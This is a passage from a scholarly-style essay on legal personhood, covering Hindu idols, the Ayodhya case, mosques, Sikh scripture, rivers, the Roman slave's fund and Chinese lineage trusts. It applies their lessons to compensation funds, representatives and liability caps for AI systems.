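According to the Ayodhya judges, the courts of that period had to protect the land from shebaits who might run it badly or sell it, and devotees from being shut out of worship. English law would have looked for a trustee, but a Hindu founder did not need to create a trust. Recognising the idol gave the land an owner, so a shebait who sold the land was selling somebody else's property. This was a small step for worshippers, who already dressed the idol, offered it meals and put it to bed. The judges also quote the lawyer Gautam Patel, who suggests that the motive may simply have been tax, since colonial officials wanted an owner's name in the land records.

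The law personifies the founder's religious purpose, and the idol merely represents it. This distinction mattered in Bengal after a river swept away an idol that a Maharaja of Burdwan had endowed with land. The Maharaja installed a replacement, but the managers refused to hold services before it because the original was gone. The Calcutta High Court held that the endowment had survived, since the land was there to pay for the worship.

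In 1904 a Madras judge remarked that the courts could have treated the community of worshippers, rather than the idol, as the legal person, and he thought the choice made no practical difference. The worshippers ultimately benefit, so the idol's ownership is mostly a convenient way to protect a large and changing group of people.

### A quarrel over where an idol should live

Shebaits also spoke for the idol, which caused trouble when they disagreed. The Mullick family of Calcutta took one such dispute to the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British India. Shaw (1925) gave the Council's opinion in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*.

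Mutty Lal Mullick, who died in 1846, installed the idol in his house and left 600 rupees a month for its worship. His adopted son, Jadulal, built a hall for it between two family houses. In 1888 Jadulal signed a deed that gave the hall to the idol and forbade anyone to remove the idol unless the family provided another hall of at least equal value. After his death, his three sons took yearly turns as shebait. Pramatha, who had received money instead of one of the two houses, set up a home elsewhere and took the idol there during his turns in 1911 and 1914. In 1917 his brother Pradyumna objected, relying on the deed.

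One lawyer argued that the idol was family property, which Jadulal had inherited outright. When the judges pressed him, he said Jadulal could have thrown it into the river. The Privy Council rejected this argument. The deed had given the idol a building but had not disposed of the idol itself, which could be housed elsewhere. Lord Shaw held that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected". The shebait expressed that will on the idol's behalf, provided the worship remained proper and the rest of the family could take part.

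Taken literally, this meant that the idol's will was whatever that year's shebait wanted. Lord Shaw saw a danger in this, because the brothers had argued about their own rights and nobody had represented the idol, although the result might seriously affect it. Nobody had represented the women of the family either, who were entitled to worship but could not serve as shebaits. The Council therefore set aside both lower courts' decisions and sent the case back for the court in Calcutta to add the women as parties, draw up a scheme for the worship and appoint a disinterested "next friend" for the idol. A next friend is someone whom a court allows to sue on behalf of a party that cannot act for itself, such as a child.

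### When the shebait is the wrongdoer

An idol normally sued through its shebait, which did not protect it if the shebait was stealing from it. The judge Lort-Williams heard such an accusation in *Sharatchandra Shee vs Dwarkanath Shee And Ors* (1930). Baidyanath Shee had endowed a family idol in 1892, and his brother Dwarkanath later became shebait. Two great-nephews accused Dwarkanath of neglecting the worship, letting the property decay and taking the income.

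The founder's deed allowed only his brothers and their sons to remove a bad shebait. All of them had died except Dwarkanath and his son, and the great-nephews accused the son of helping him. The endowment was private, so no member of the public could intervene. Dwarkanath's lawyer concluded that the law offered no remedy and that his client could throw the idol into the Ganges and keep the land.

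Lort-Williams agreed that the great-nephews had no rights under the deed. But nobody could expect a shebait to sue himself, so the judge appointed one of the great-nephews, Sharatchandra, as the idol's next friend. His reason was that Sharatchandra had no interest in the property, the same fact that prevented Sharatchandra from suing for himself.

A next friend can also be careless, and Ali (1941), in *Tarit Bhusan Rai And Anr. vs Sri Sri Iswar Sridhar Salagram Shila*, had to decide who should bear the consequences. In 1925 a shebait named Jogesh Chandra Chandra sued members of his family for a declaration that the idol's land belonged to him. They consented, the idol was not a party, and he won the decree within three months. He then borrowed 15,000 rupees against part of the land. In 1933, two days before a court sale to repay the debt, his daughter Anupama sued as the idol's next friend.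 She repeatedly asked for adjournments until the court dismissed her case. Jogesh died, and in 1936 his son Krishna, now one of the shebaits, sued again on the idol's behalf.

The lenders argued that the idol had already had its chance in court. Justice Nasim Ali compared the idol with a child, since both can own property but need somebody else to manage it and go to court for them. Unlike a child, an idol can make contracts and gets no extra time to bring a claim, but he thought it deserved the same protection from a grossly negligent representative. Anupama had not produced the registered deeds of endowment, which were all she needed. In any case, she was a worshipper and not a shebait, so she could sue to protect her own right to worship but could not exercise the idol's right to sue. The idol kept its land and the lenders lost their security.

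This rule protects the idol at the expense of outsiders. The Chief Justice of Bombay had objected, in a case about a child, that the winning side cannot make the other side's guardian do the job properly. The lenders' loss is easier to accept because the endowment deeds were registered, although the lenders could point to a court decree in Jogesh's favour. The idol's legal personality gave it a version of entity shielding, and people who had trusted its manager bore the loss.

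In 1969 India's Supreme Court held that a deity also counted as an "individual" for income tax, and that its shebaits had to pay the tax on its behalf. The judges saw no reason to exempt an owner that could collect rent and sue for it. Exempting deities would have given wealthy families a way to shelter income. The deity could meet this obligation because the tax came out of its endowment.

### Ayodhya: the deity and the ground

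The Ayodhya case was a dispute over about 1,500 square yards of land in northern India. Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born there, and a mosque had stood on the site for centuries. In December 1949 a group of fifty or sixty people broke into the mosque and placed idols of Ram under its central dome. Hindus and Muslims then filed lawsuits over the site. In 1989 a retired judge, Deoki Nandan Agarwala, filed another suit as next friend of two plaintiffs, the deity Ram and the birthplace. A crowd demolished the mosque in 1992, and in 2010 the Allahabad High Court divided the land equally among three of the parties.

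The Supreme Court of India readily accepted that the deity was a legal person. People had worshipped Ram there for several hundred years, and recognising the deity would protect that worship even without a deed of gift. Counsel for the Sunni Waqf Board, the main Muslim claimant, also accepted the deity's legal personality. The judges treated the deity's ownership of this particular land as a separate question, to be decided on the evidence.

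The claim that the birthplace was itself a legal person was bolder. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that if the ground was a person, nobody else could possess it or gain title to it through the passage of time, and no court could divide it. The Muslim claim would then have failed whatever the evidence about who had used the site.

The judges started from the purpose of legal personality. Courts had allowed ships to be sued because the owners might be on the other side of the world, and had allowed idols to own land because donors had given it to them. The judges held that each new legal person's rights should go no further than the problem required. A judge who keeps adding rights for other purposes loses the benefit of the original rule.

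They found no such problem at Ayodhya. Nobody had donated the birthplace, so no gift needed an owner. Courts could already protect worshippers' access and deal with bad managers, and ordinary property law could settle who had title. All the parties had also treated the site as ordinary land throughout a century of litigation before 1989.

It was also unclear what the legal person would consist of. One High Court judge had asked whether a god's birthplace meant a room, a house or a whole city, though he still found that the birthplace was a legal person. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that worshippers marked the boundary when they walked around the site in prayer. The Supreme Court regarded the walk as an act of worship that could not fix a boundary. An English court had raised a similar difficulty in 1991, when a temple in Tamil Nadu claimed a bronze Shiva sold in London. The judges observed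 that if God were the legal person, two temples in dispute would be a single party suing itself.

The lawyers then argued that the land was a deity that had revealed itself, as Hindus believe a god does when a rock or a piece of ice takes its shape. The judges accepted that such things could be legal persons, but found that this ground had no feature that set it apart from other ground. They feared that recognizing land without such a feature would "open the floodgates" to claims over every place where a god was supposed to have married or ascended to heaven.

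The judges' strongest objection was that someone outside the religion could lose a valid title because of a belief that no court may question. Courts had recognised idols as legal persons to protect endowments, and the judges refused to let the idea become a "trojan horse" for wiping out every rival claim on the strength of one community's faith. They considered this incompatible with India's secular constitution.

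After weighing the evidence of possession and worship, the court still awarded the deity the whole site. It told the government to set up a trust to build a temple, and ordered five acres elsewhere for a mosque. The Muslim parties lost the land, but only after a hearing on title, which would have been pointless if the court had accepted the argument about the birthplace.

The choice of next friend was less satisfactory. Agarwala was a trustee of a body founded in 1985 to build a new temple on the site, and the lawsuit asked the court to stop anyone from obstructing the construction. The Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu order that claimed to be the shebait, said the suit was meant to damage its own title. The court rejected the order's claim and let the suit proceed. Still, Agarwala was hardly disinterested in the way Lord Shaw had wanted, because he was already committed to a new temple and so was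 unlikely to consider whether the deity might accept a shared site.

### A mosque and a scripture

Plaintiffs in an earlier case tried much the same argument for a mosque in Lahore, as Rankin (1940) explained for the Privy Council in *Masjid Shahid Ganj Mosque vs Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak*. The mosque's founder had dedicated the building in 1722, but Sikhs had held it since about 1762. In July 1935 its Sikh custodians demolished it or connived at its demolition. Eighteen plaintiffs sued that October, the first being the mosque itself, meaning the site and the building. They apparently hoped that a person, unlike a piece of property, could not be lost through the passage of time.

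Rankin held that the claim was far too late, because twelve years' possession by someone else extinguished title to waqf land as it did to other land. Making the mosque a person would not have helped, since the same time limits applied to land owned by Hindu idols. He saw no need for a new person when the mutawalli or a worshipper could sue, and warned that the special position of idols gave "no general licence" to invent others. He held that a mosque could not sue or be sued in India's courts, but left open whether a Muslim institution might be a juristic person for some other purpose. *The mosque as juristic person*, an essay that follows the question from Lahore to Ayodhya, relates the outcome to the colonial government's priorities as well as to legal doctrine.

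Sixty years later, the Indian Supreme Court ruled in *Shriomani Gurudwara Prabandhak Committee, Amritsar Vs. Shri Som Nath Dass & Ors* (Misra, 2000) that the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, is a juristic person. Villagers in Punjab had given land to a family so that it would feed and shelter travellers. The family neglected the travellers and had the land recorded in its own name. In the 1920s a revenue officer investigated and re-registered the land in the name of the scripture. Decades later the family's descendants argued that the new entry was void because a book could not own anything, and the High Court agreed.

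Justice Misra reversed that decision. Sikhs have regarded the scripture as their living Guru since the last human Guru ended the succession, and they make gifts to it as Hindus do to an idol. The High Court had also thought that such a person could not exist without an appointed manager, but Misra replied that a court could arrange the management itself. He miscited the Lahore case as confirming that a mosque was a juristic person, although Rankin had expressly declined to decide that.

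These results make more sense in light of who stood to lose, though they look inconsistent as judgments about which sacred objects deserve to be persons. Recognizing the scripture as a person defeated a family that had taken property entrusted to it, just as recognizing the idol had defeated Jogesh. Recognizing the mosque at Lahore and the birthplace at Ayodhya would have defeated outsiders with competing claims, and the judges refused to do so.

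### Rivers with and without guardians

In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons to protect them from pollution and encroachment. It relied on the rulings about idols and the Sikh scripture, and it gave the rivers the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person. It appointed three officials, including the state's chief secretary and its chief legal officer, to act as the rivers' parents.

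Uttarakhand's government appealed, noting that the rivers flow through several other states, where its officials had no authority. It also asked who would pay if the Ganges flooded and victims sued the river for damages. The river had no money, so the victims might have claimed against the chief secretary or the state treasury. The Supreme Court stayed the order in July 2017, less than four months after it was made.

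New Zealand's parliament passed its law on the Whanganui River in the same month as the Uttarakhand ruling, but after years of negotiation with the river's Māori tribes, whose claims went back to the nineteenth century. The river has two guardians, one nominated by the tribes and the other by the government, who act in its name and are responsible for its liabilities. The Act transferred the government's share of the riverbed to the river and set up a fund of NZ$30 million for its health. It did not change existing private property rights.

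The Act provides a spokesman and a source of money, which the Indian order largely failed to do. A claimant against the river would know whom to approach, though a catastrophic flood could cost far more than the NZ$30 million available. A legislature is better placed than a court to make such arrangements because it can allocate money and bargain with the people affected.

### Who could speak for an AI system?

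An AI system could own a compensation fund as an idol owns its land. Suppose the law gave a system £2 million to pay for accidents, and its developer moved £1.5 million into the developer's own account. The transfer would be wrongful because the system owned the money, just as the idol's ownership defeated Jogesh's mortgage. But the developer also controls the system and, like Dwarkanath, would not sue itself. The fund would be safe only if someone else could discover the loss and sue, and a court could order the money returned.

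The Ayodhya principle that rights should match the reason for granting them would also limit what the status does. If the purpose is to stop the developer from taking money out of the fund, the system needs to be able to own money and to sue through a representative. It does not need to replace the developer as defendant when the damage exceeds £2 million. If it replaced the developer, the status would become the Trojan horse that the judges feared, because a protection for victims would shield the developer from their claims.

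Finding a disinterested representative is the harder part. Injured people, like the worshippers, can sue to protect their own interest, but someone the system will injure next year has no reason to watch the fund today. A regulator has the staff to inspect the accounts, but its government may use the same system or want the developer to stay in the country, and after Uttarakhand it might fear having to pay the claims itself. An independent accountant or lawyer would have fewer conflicts of interest if a court appointed them and the fund paid them at a fixed rate. A representative the developer could dismiss would be much like a shebait.

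An independent representative can still fail by being idle or uninformed, as Anupama's lost case shows. The representative would need access to the system's logs and the developer's accounts, as well as money to litigate. The Whanganui arrangement suggests balancing interests instead of looking for a representative who has none. The developer could nominate one guardian and an organisation for accident victims the other, and a judge could settle disagreements. The guardians would also need to know which system they represented, and a model that runs in thousands of copies is as hard to delimit as a god's birthplace.

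Unlike an idol, an AI system can produce statements about what it wants, so a court would not have to rely solely on a guardian's account of its will. But a judge would have to treat those statements with suspicion, much as judges treated the consent of Jogesh's family, because the developer can retrain the system until it asks for whatever suits the developer. A written purpose that the developer could not alter, such as paying accident claims, would give the representative a more reliable guide, just as a shebait must follow the founder's deed. If the status existed for the system's own sake, no such deed would settle what was good for it. The representative's task would then be closer to that of a child's guardian, but without the experience of childhood that every guardian can draw on.

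## Business without a corporate person in Rome and China

British Indian judges protected a temple's land by treating the idol as its owner. Roman masters and Chinese families more often set property apart without creating a new owner. The land or money stayed with people the law already recognised, and custom or a magistrate's rules determined who could claim against it. Some lawyers want to revive the Roman arrangement for software agents, so that people who deal with an agent could claim against a fund without anyone having to create a new legal person.

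### Treasuries, clubs and tax companies

Rome did have bodies that outlived the people in them. The fiscus, the emperor's treasury, went to court against private people and could lose. The emperor Nerva (AD 96–98) appointed a praetor, a senior magistrate in charge of lawsuits, to hear these cases, and Pliny the Younger praised his successor, Trajan, because the treasury often lost. Modern scholars disagree about whether the fiscus owned its assets itself or was the emperor's property under another name. A claimant probably cared less about that question than about having a judge who would rule against the treasury.

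Towns, guilds and burial clubs also held property of their own. According to *Incomplete Organizations* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2014), a member's private creditors almost certainly could not seize a guild's assets, so the Romans knew about entity shielding. They did not extend it to ordinary partnerships. Under Roman rules, Anna's bank could have claimed her half of the furniture workshop on equal terms with the timber supplier. The supplier would also have needed both Anna and Boris to agree to the contract, because for most of Roman history one partner could not bind another.

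The main exception was the societas publicanorum, a company of contractors that served the state. The Roman Republic auctioned contracts to build public works, supply weapons, run mines and collect taxes, and from the third century BC investors bid for them through these companies. The lead investor pledged his land as security. Active members were liable for the company's debts, while passive investors risked only the assets they had pledged. Their shares seem to have been tradable, and the company carried on when a member died.

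This resembles a modern limited partnership, but the evidence is thin. Most of it comes from letters and other non-legal writing, and the largest recorded membership is nineteen full members, who may have belonged to three different companies. The form faded under the emperors, who distrusted strong organisations outside the state. Like the Ottoman tax farmers, these investors depended on a government that could stop dealing with them. The legal historian Andreas Fleckner, in an abstract on Legal History Blog (2014), argues more generally that no Roman business form produced large firms with publicly traded shares because investors found it hard to commit capital for long.

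### A slave's fund

Most private business stayed inside the household. Its head, the oldest living man in the male line, owned almost everything that his children and slaves acquired. Romans of high rank thought trade demeaning, so many left it to slaves, some of them captives from societies with more commercial experience. A master would give a slave a peculium, a fund of money, goods or land to manage. The fund still belonged to the master and returned to him when the slave died, but some masters promised freedom to a slave who increased it by an agreed amount.

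Under the older civil law, a master owed nothing on his slave's contracts, so giving a slave credit was very risky. From about the second century BC, praetors let creditors sue the master. Gaius's *Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook of the second century AD, lists these claims. A creditor could recover more from a master who had been more involved.

Suppose a slave called Stichus deals in cloth with a fund worth 100 aurei (gold coins), all of it trading stock. He owes a wool merchant 150 and his master 50. How much the merchant can recover depends on what the master did.

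| The master's involvement | What the merchant can claim | Merchant receives |
|---|---|---|
| He ordered the purchase, or appointed Stichus to run the shop | The whole debt, from any of the master's property | 150 |
| He knew that Stichus was trading with the fund | A proportionate share of the business's assets, with the master ranking equally | 75 |
| He did not know | Whatever the fund holds after the master has deducted his own 50 | 50 |
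| He did not know, but wool worth 20 went into blankets for his household | The same, plus the value of the benefit | 70 |

Gaius explains the first rule by saying that someone who sells on a master's order relies on the master's credit. Praetors applied the same reasoning to a master who put someone in charge of a ship or a shop, even a free person or someone else's slave, but only for debts of that business. A master who merely knew about the trading still had only limited liability, but he lost the right to be paid first.

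In about 222, a creditor called Callistus asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could sue a slave's owner for a debt that exceeded the fund, as Zwalve recounts in *Callistus's Case*. The owner replied that his liability stopped at the fund. To recover more than the fund under Gaius's rules, Callistus would have had to show that the owner had ordered the deal or put the slave in charge of the business.

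Creditors could tolerate the cap only if the fund had something in it. The *Digest*, a sixth-century collection of the jurists' writings, contains detailed rules on this (translated in Scott 1932). A master had to deliver property for it to count as part of the fund, and the jurist Pomponius wrote that a fund should grow "not by words but by business matters". Money the master owed the slave for work on the master's affairs could also count.

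But the master could also take back the whole fund. Creditors then had to prove that he had withdrawn the money to cheat them. If he sold the slave, they could still sue him for a year. The accounts were little help, because they recorded debts and credits without double entry and nobody independent checked them. A master had good reason to understate the fund and overstate what the slave owed him. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020), in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, conclude that careful creditors would have charged more interest or asked for security, which limited how much such a business could borrow.

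The jurists would still divide a single fund for the creditors' benefit. Ulpian considered a slave who used one fund to run a shop at Bucinum and another across the Tiber. He thought that each shop's stock should go to that shop's creditors, since otherwise some creditors would shift their losses onto others. This would separate the shops' assets without making either shop a legal person.

### How close it came to limited liability

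Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti argued in *Early elements of the corporate form* (2009), a working version of their 2011 article, that in practice the slave-run business had all the distinctive features of a modern corporation: it could continue over time, act through an agent, limit its owner's liability and shield its own assets. They point out that, paradoxically, praetors created the limit on liability by increasing it, since masters had previously not been liable at all.

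Hansmann and colleagues accept the limited liability but doubt the shielding. A special rule gave creditors priority in the fund that held a son's army earnings, and they infer that other funds had no such rule. Suppose Stichus owes his master nothing and the wool merchant 100, and the fund holds 100. The master then goes bankrupt with no other property and a debt of 300 to a banker. The merchant would receive the full 100 if he came first, but only 25 if he and the banker ranked equally. In the second case, his claim would be limited to the fund, yet he would have to share it with everyone the master owed. Hansmann and colleagues call this a sort of "anti-entity" because it leaves a business creditor worse off than having no separation at all.

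The sources are unclear, and some specialists think the fund's creditors did come before the master's personal creditors. Even if they did not, creditors of one slave's business could not reach the funds of the master's other slaves, so each business was safe from the failure of the rest. Hansmann and colleagues also see a reason to withhold full priority, since with it a master close to ruin could have moved his private wealth into a slave's fund, away from his personal lenders, and gambled with it.

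Most of these businesses seem to have stayed small. When several masters owned a slave together, each had to watch the others in case one of them drained the fund. If it takes effort *m* for one owner to watch another, *n* owners need *n*(*n* − 1)*m* in total, which is 2*m* for two owners and 90*m* for ten. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci use this arithmetic to explain why such businesses did not grow. It is only an illustration, since no Roman records measure *m*, and historians dispute how often masters shared a slave for business.

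### The digital peculium

In *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*, an article for the Society for Computers and Law, the lawyer Andrew Katz proposed applying these rules to software that makes contracts. He thought the Roman rules balanced protecting masters from a slave's bad bargains with reassuring the people who dealt with the slave. The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls the modern version a "digital peculium". An owner would set money aside for an agent's dealings, and people who dealt with the agent could claim up to that amount. The owner would remain the party to the contract and the defendant in court.

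The agent would therefore need no legal personality. Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, complains that scholars and policymakers confuse agents, who can create obligations for somebody else, with persons, who have obligations. A Roman slave could be an agent without being a person. Izumo, in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, likewise regards electronic personhood as premature and turns to the peculium as an alternative.

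Owners will probably set up such funds anyway. *How to Count AIs* predicts that people will not trust AI agents with unlimited access to their bank accounts and will look for ways to wall off some of their assets. A company can already give a purchasing agent a prepaid account. The law has to decide whether the company can owe more than the account holds.

Suppose a wholesaler puts £50,000 in such an account, and the agent orders £200,000 of components that nobody needs. Under ordinary rules for electronic contracts, the wholesaler would normally owe the full price. With a digital peculium it would owe £50,000, and the supplier would lose up to £150,000. Roman law gave creditors a capped claim where they had had none before, while the modern cap would take away most of a claim they already have. The Roman precedent therefore supports the modern cap much less than the shared name suggests.

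Gaius would not have applied the cap to this wholesaler either, because it put the agent in charge of purchasing, and a master who put a slave in charge of a shop owed the whole debt. Most companies that use AI agents give them a job to do, so a faithful copy of the Roman rules would usually leave the companies fully liable. The cap would suit someone who gave an agent £1,000 to trade as it pleased and took no further part. *Operational Agency* rightly stresses that the Roman claims depended on how far the master had authorised the deal. A reformer who borrows only the cap loses those degrees of liability.

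A cap on contract debts could be fair to suppliers who knew about it, as with a limited company, but not to a stranger whom the agent injures. Roman law had a separate claim for a slave's wrongs, under which the master could either pay the damages or hand over the slave. Software has no real counterpart to this, or to the sale of an indebted slave in Islamic law. If a digital peculium is to cover damage as well as debts, as Leibo and colleagues propose, the fund has to be a minimum guarantee and not a cap on liability.

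The slave's fund was also real money that the master stood to lose. A developer might state in its terms of service that each agent has £50,000 behind it, or keep the money in an account that it can empty in seconds. Under the Roman rule on delivery, the bare statement would not be enough, but the rest of Roman law would do little to stop the developer from emptying the account. The deduction rule would be especially dangerous, because a developer that charged its agent £45,000 for computing power could deduct that first, leaving only £5,000 for everyone else. A modern fund would need an independent holder, and the developer's own claims would have to rank last.

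The fund would also need entity shielding, which would protect its assets from the developer's lenders. The peculium probably lacked this protection, but a trust can provide it without creating a new legal person. Someone would still have to stop a failing developer from hiding its own assets in the fund, much as Hansmann and colleagues imagine a Roman master hiding assets in a peculium.

Chesterman objects to the analogy because he thinks discarded laws associated with slavery are a poor argument for a new legal structure, and that comparing AI systems with oppressed human beings risks trivialising the struggle for human rights. His objection does not show that a compulsory fund would work badly, since deposits and minimum capital can be justified without the Roman example, but it does weaken the claim that Rome has already tested the idea. Slaves were human beings who could judge a bargain,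 hoped to earn their freedom and faced violence if they displeased their masters. We cannot tell how much of the system's success came from the legal rules and how much from that hope and fear.

### Land that belonged to the ancestors

Chinese families needed a way to keep property together because custom divided a father's estate equally among his sons. Suppose a man has twelve acres and three sons, each of whom also has three sons. If the family divides everything, each grandson ends up with one and a third acres. If it first sets three acres aside in the name of an ancestral hall, each grandson gets one acre and the three acres remain whole. The rent from those three acres pays for sacrifices to the ancestors and perhaps a school. The branches of the family share any surplus and often take turns managing the land, which no branch can sell alone.

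These lineage trusts held businesses as well as land. In Zigong, a town in Sichuan, some trusts owned brine wells and ran salt firms for generations. Investors from different families also held shares in wells under written contracts. In an abstract on Legal History Blog (2018), the legal scholar Teemu Ruskola rejects Max Weber's claim that traditional China lacked the legal forms for capitalist enterprise, arguing that the Chinese ran "clan corporations" before European law arrived. He admits that "corporation law" sounds anachronistic here.

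A lineage trust, like a waqf, kept property together for a purpose, but its beneficiaries were relatives who could watch the manager and complain to the elders or the county magistrate. This oversight was a real check on theft from the family, but it did much less to protect an outsider with an unpaid bill, who had no public accounts to read and might be asking the manager's own relatives for justice. Political protection also mattered for large firms. *The History of Corporate Ownership in China* (Goetzmann and Köll, 2005) traces how much the biggest family businesses, such as those of the Yangzhou salt merchants, relied on government patronage.

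### The Company Law of 1904

The imperial government tried to create the missing corporate form by statute. In April 1903, after defeats by Japan and the Western powers, the Qing court ordered three officials to compile a commercial code. The Ministry of Commerce issued China's first Company Law on 21 January 1904, as the historian William Kirby recounts in *China Unincorporated*. Firms could now register as companies, and their shareholders could have limited liability. The law also required equal treatment of shares, according to *Lessons from the Evolution of Corporations and Shareholder Rights in China* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). This mattered because officials often invested alongside merchants.

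Only a few hundred firms registered under the law in its first years, in a country of some 400 million people. *The Modern State and the Rise of the Business Corporation* (Zhang and Morley, 2023) concludes that almost no businesses used it. Chinese reformers had worried about the shortage of companies since at least 1893, when the diplomat Xue Fucheng and the merchant Zheng Guanying published essays on it under the same title. Kirby's 1995 article revived the question, and Yu's *Rethinking the Kirby Puzzle* follows the debate it started.

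If Ruskola is right, many owners did not need the law. A family that already held its salt wells in a trust and raised money by contract would have gained little from registering. It would also have had to give officials information about its ownership and capital, and outside shareholders might have demanded a say in the firm. CLS Blue Sky Blog blames constant state interference and argues that a government-centred model usually stifles companies. On this view, staying unregistered was a sensible way to avoid the state's attention.

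Zhang and Morley put more weight on the state's limitations. They argue that corporations need a state with strong legal and administrative capacities as well as demand from business. Limited liability does little for a shareholder if a local magistrate has never heard of it and lets the firm's creditor take the shareholder's house. Entity shielding also does little if no court will stop a shareholder's creditor from seizing the firm's looms.

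In the late nineteenth century, foreign corporations grew strongly in China's treaty ports, where foreigners could trade under their own laws, and Chinese merchants bought shares in them. So some Chinese investors did want the corporate form when working courts and registers supported it, much as the Ottoman founders of corporations relied on foreign protection. This is evidence against the idea that custom met every need. But the ports also had more trade, more capital and better protection from Chinese officials, so comparing them with the rest of China does not isolate the effect of the courts.

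Roman masters and Chinese lineages show that people can set assets apart for a business without creating a new person, provided that someone enforces the separation. The Company Law shows that a new status achieves little without that enforcement. The European Parliament's proposed register of robots would have depended on enforcement too. An entry stating that a robot has a £1 million fund would help an injured cyclist only if an official had checked the account, the cyclist could read the entry, and a court would order the holder of the money to pay.

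## Limited liability and harm to outsiders: theory and measurement

People who live beside a chemical plant cannot refuse the risk of a leak the way a merchant could refuse to sell to a Roman slave whose fund he doubted. Economic theory predicts that a business with few assets to lose will take too few precautions against harming such people. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to test whether this happens.

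### A party that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. An injurer who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything. The threat of damages therefore gives such injurers too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a backer puts £1 million into an AI person that runs a chemical store beside a housing estate. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a leak, which would cost the neighbours £10 million. Better testing and monitoring would cost £60,000 a year and reduce the chance to 1 per cent.

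A backer who had to pay for the whole harm would expect to lose £200,000 a year without the tests and £100,000 with them, so this backer would spend £60,000 on the tests. If the backer can lose only the AI person's £1 million, the tests reduce the expected loss from £20,000 to £10,000, which is too little to justify their cost. Each million pounds the backer could lose makes the tests worth another £10,000 a year, so they pay for themselves only when the backer could lose more than £6 million.

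Limited liability also affects whether the store operates at all. Suppose it earns £50,000 a year before any accident costs. A backer with £1 million at stake expects to lose £20,000 a year to accidents, so he keeps the store open. The neighbours expect to bear another £180,000 a year in uncompensated losses. A fully liable backer would close the store, because running it safely would cost £160,000 a year even with the tests.

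These figures assume strict liability. If the backer were liable only for negligence, and a court could tell whether it had carried out the tests, testing would remove the liability entirely. The backer would avoid a 2 per cent chance of losing its stake, so the tests would be worth their cost once £3 million was at stake. Shavell shows more generally that injurers start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under a negligence rule than under strict liability. But the neighbours would receive nothing if a leak happened despite the tests.

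The theory has a known exception. A company that pays for precautions with money it would lose in an accident anyway bears less than their full cost, and may even take too much precaution. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution* finds that this excess can never happen when precautions reduce only the size of the harm and not its probability. The effect is tiny in our example, where paying for the tests out of the AI person's own funds lowers the threshold from £6 million to £5.94 million.

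### Capital, insurance and joint liability

The table applies the main remedies to the chemical store. The yearly cost is the backer's average loss, plus any insurance premium and the cost of the tests. It leaves out the cost of tying up capital.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost without tests | Yearly cost with tests | Does the backer test? | Neighbours receive after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backer liable for everything | £200,000 | £160,000 | Yes | £10 million |
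| Only the AI person's £1 million at stake | £20,000 | £70,000 | No | £1 million |
| Compulsory capital of £7 million | £140,000 | £130,000 | Yes | £7 million |
| Compulsory insurance of £10 million, priced on care | £200,000 | £160,000 | Yes | £10 million |
| Compulsory insurance of £10 million, one price for all | £200,000 | £260,000 | No | £10 million |
| Joint liability, backer has another £9 million | £200,000 | £160,000 | Yes | £10 million |
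| Joint liability, backer has another £3 million | £80,000 | £100,000 | No | £4 million |

A capital requirement gets the backer to run the tests only if it is above the threshold. If the law required £5 million, the neighbours would receive five times as much as before, but the backer would still skip the tests. A high minimum also keeps out firms that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause but not for the worst case. A firm with £500,000 could afford the tests and the £100,000 average loss, but could not find £7 million. The best minimum is therefore always less than the full harm in the model that *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) uses to compare the two remedies.

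The capital must also be the backer's own money. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that secured lenders collect before accident victims. If £6 million of the AI person's £7 million were a bank loan secured on its assets, the bank would take the first £6 million after a leak. The neighbours would receive £1 million and the backer would lose £1 million, as before.

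Splitting a business into several legal persons has a similar effect. Suppose the backer owns ten such stores and has put £1 million into each. If one legal person owned them all, a leak at any store could cost the backer the whole £10 million, and testing would save about £100,000 a year per store. If each store's AI system were its own legal person, testing would save only £10,000 a year per store. The backer would have invested the same total but lost its reason to be careful. Software is easy to copy, so a law that made every copy a legal person would make such splitting very cheap.

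Compulsory insurance keeps out fewer firms, because a firm needs only the premium. If the insurer can check whether the backer has carried out the tests, it will charge £100,000 if it has and £200,000 if it has not. Testing then saves the backer £100,000, the same as if it were liable for all the harm. Partial cover can also change the backer's behaviour, and in this example £6 million on top of the AI person's own £1 million would be enough.

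An insurer that cannot check whether a backer has done the tests has to charge every backer the same premium. The backer then gains nothing from testing, so it stops, and the insurer has to charge £200,000. This can be worse than having no insurance, since a backer with £7 million of its own at stake would have done the tests. Shavell describes an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. It might cut back on inspections and staff training that its insurer could not observe, whereas without the policy it would have had its own $200 million to protect. But the insurance would still compensate the neighbours, and the premium would deter anyone from running a store that earned only £50,000 a year.

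Few backers would voluntarily buy enough insurance. Without it, the backer with £1 million at stake loses an average of £20,000 a year. Nine-tenths of a full premium would pay for harm that the backer could otherwise leave to the neighbours. The insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that about a third of its 350,000 ordinary business policies had limits of around $300,000 per accident, a third around $500,000 and a third around $1 million. Only about one firm in forty carried $5 million or more of additional cover.

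Hansmann and Kraakman explain why insurance limits may have been too low even though Aetna paid out the full limit on only about 100 claims a year. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets and $50 million of insurance causes $150 million of damage, and the victims have a two-thirds chance of winning at trial. They could collect at most $60 million, so a trial is worth $40 million to them on average, and they would settle for $45 million. The insurer then pays less than the limit, even though the victims are left $105 million short.

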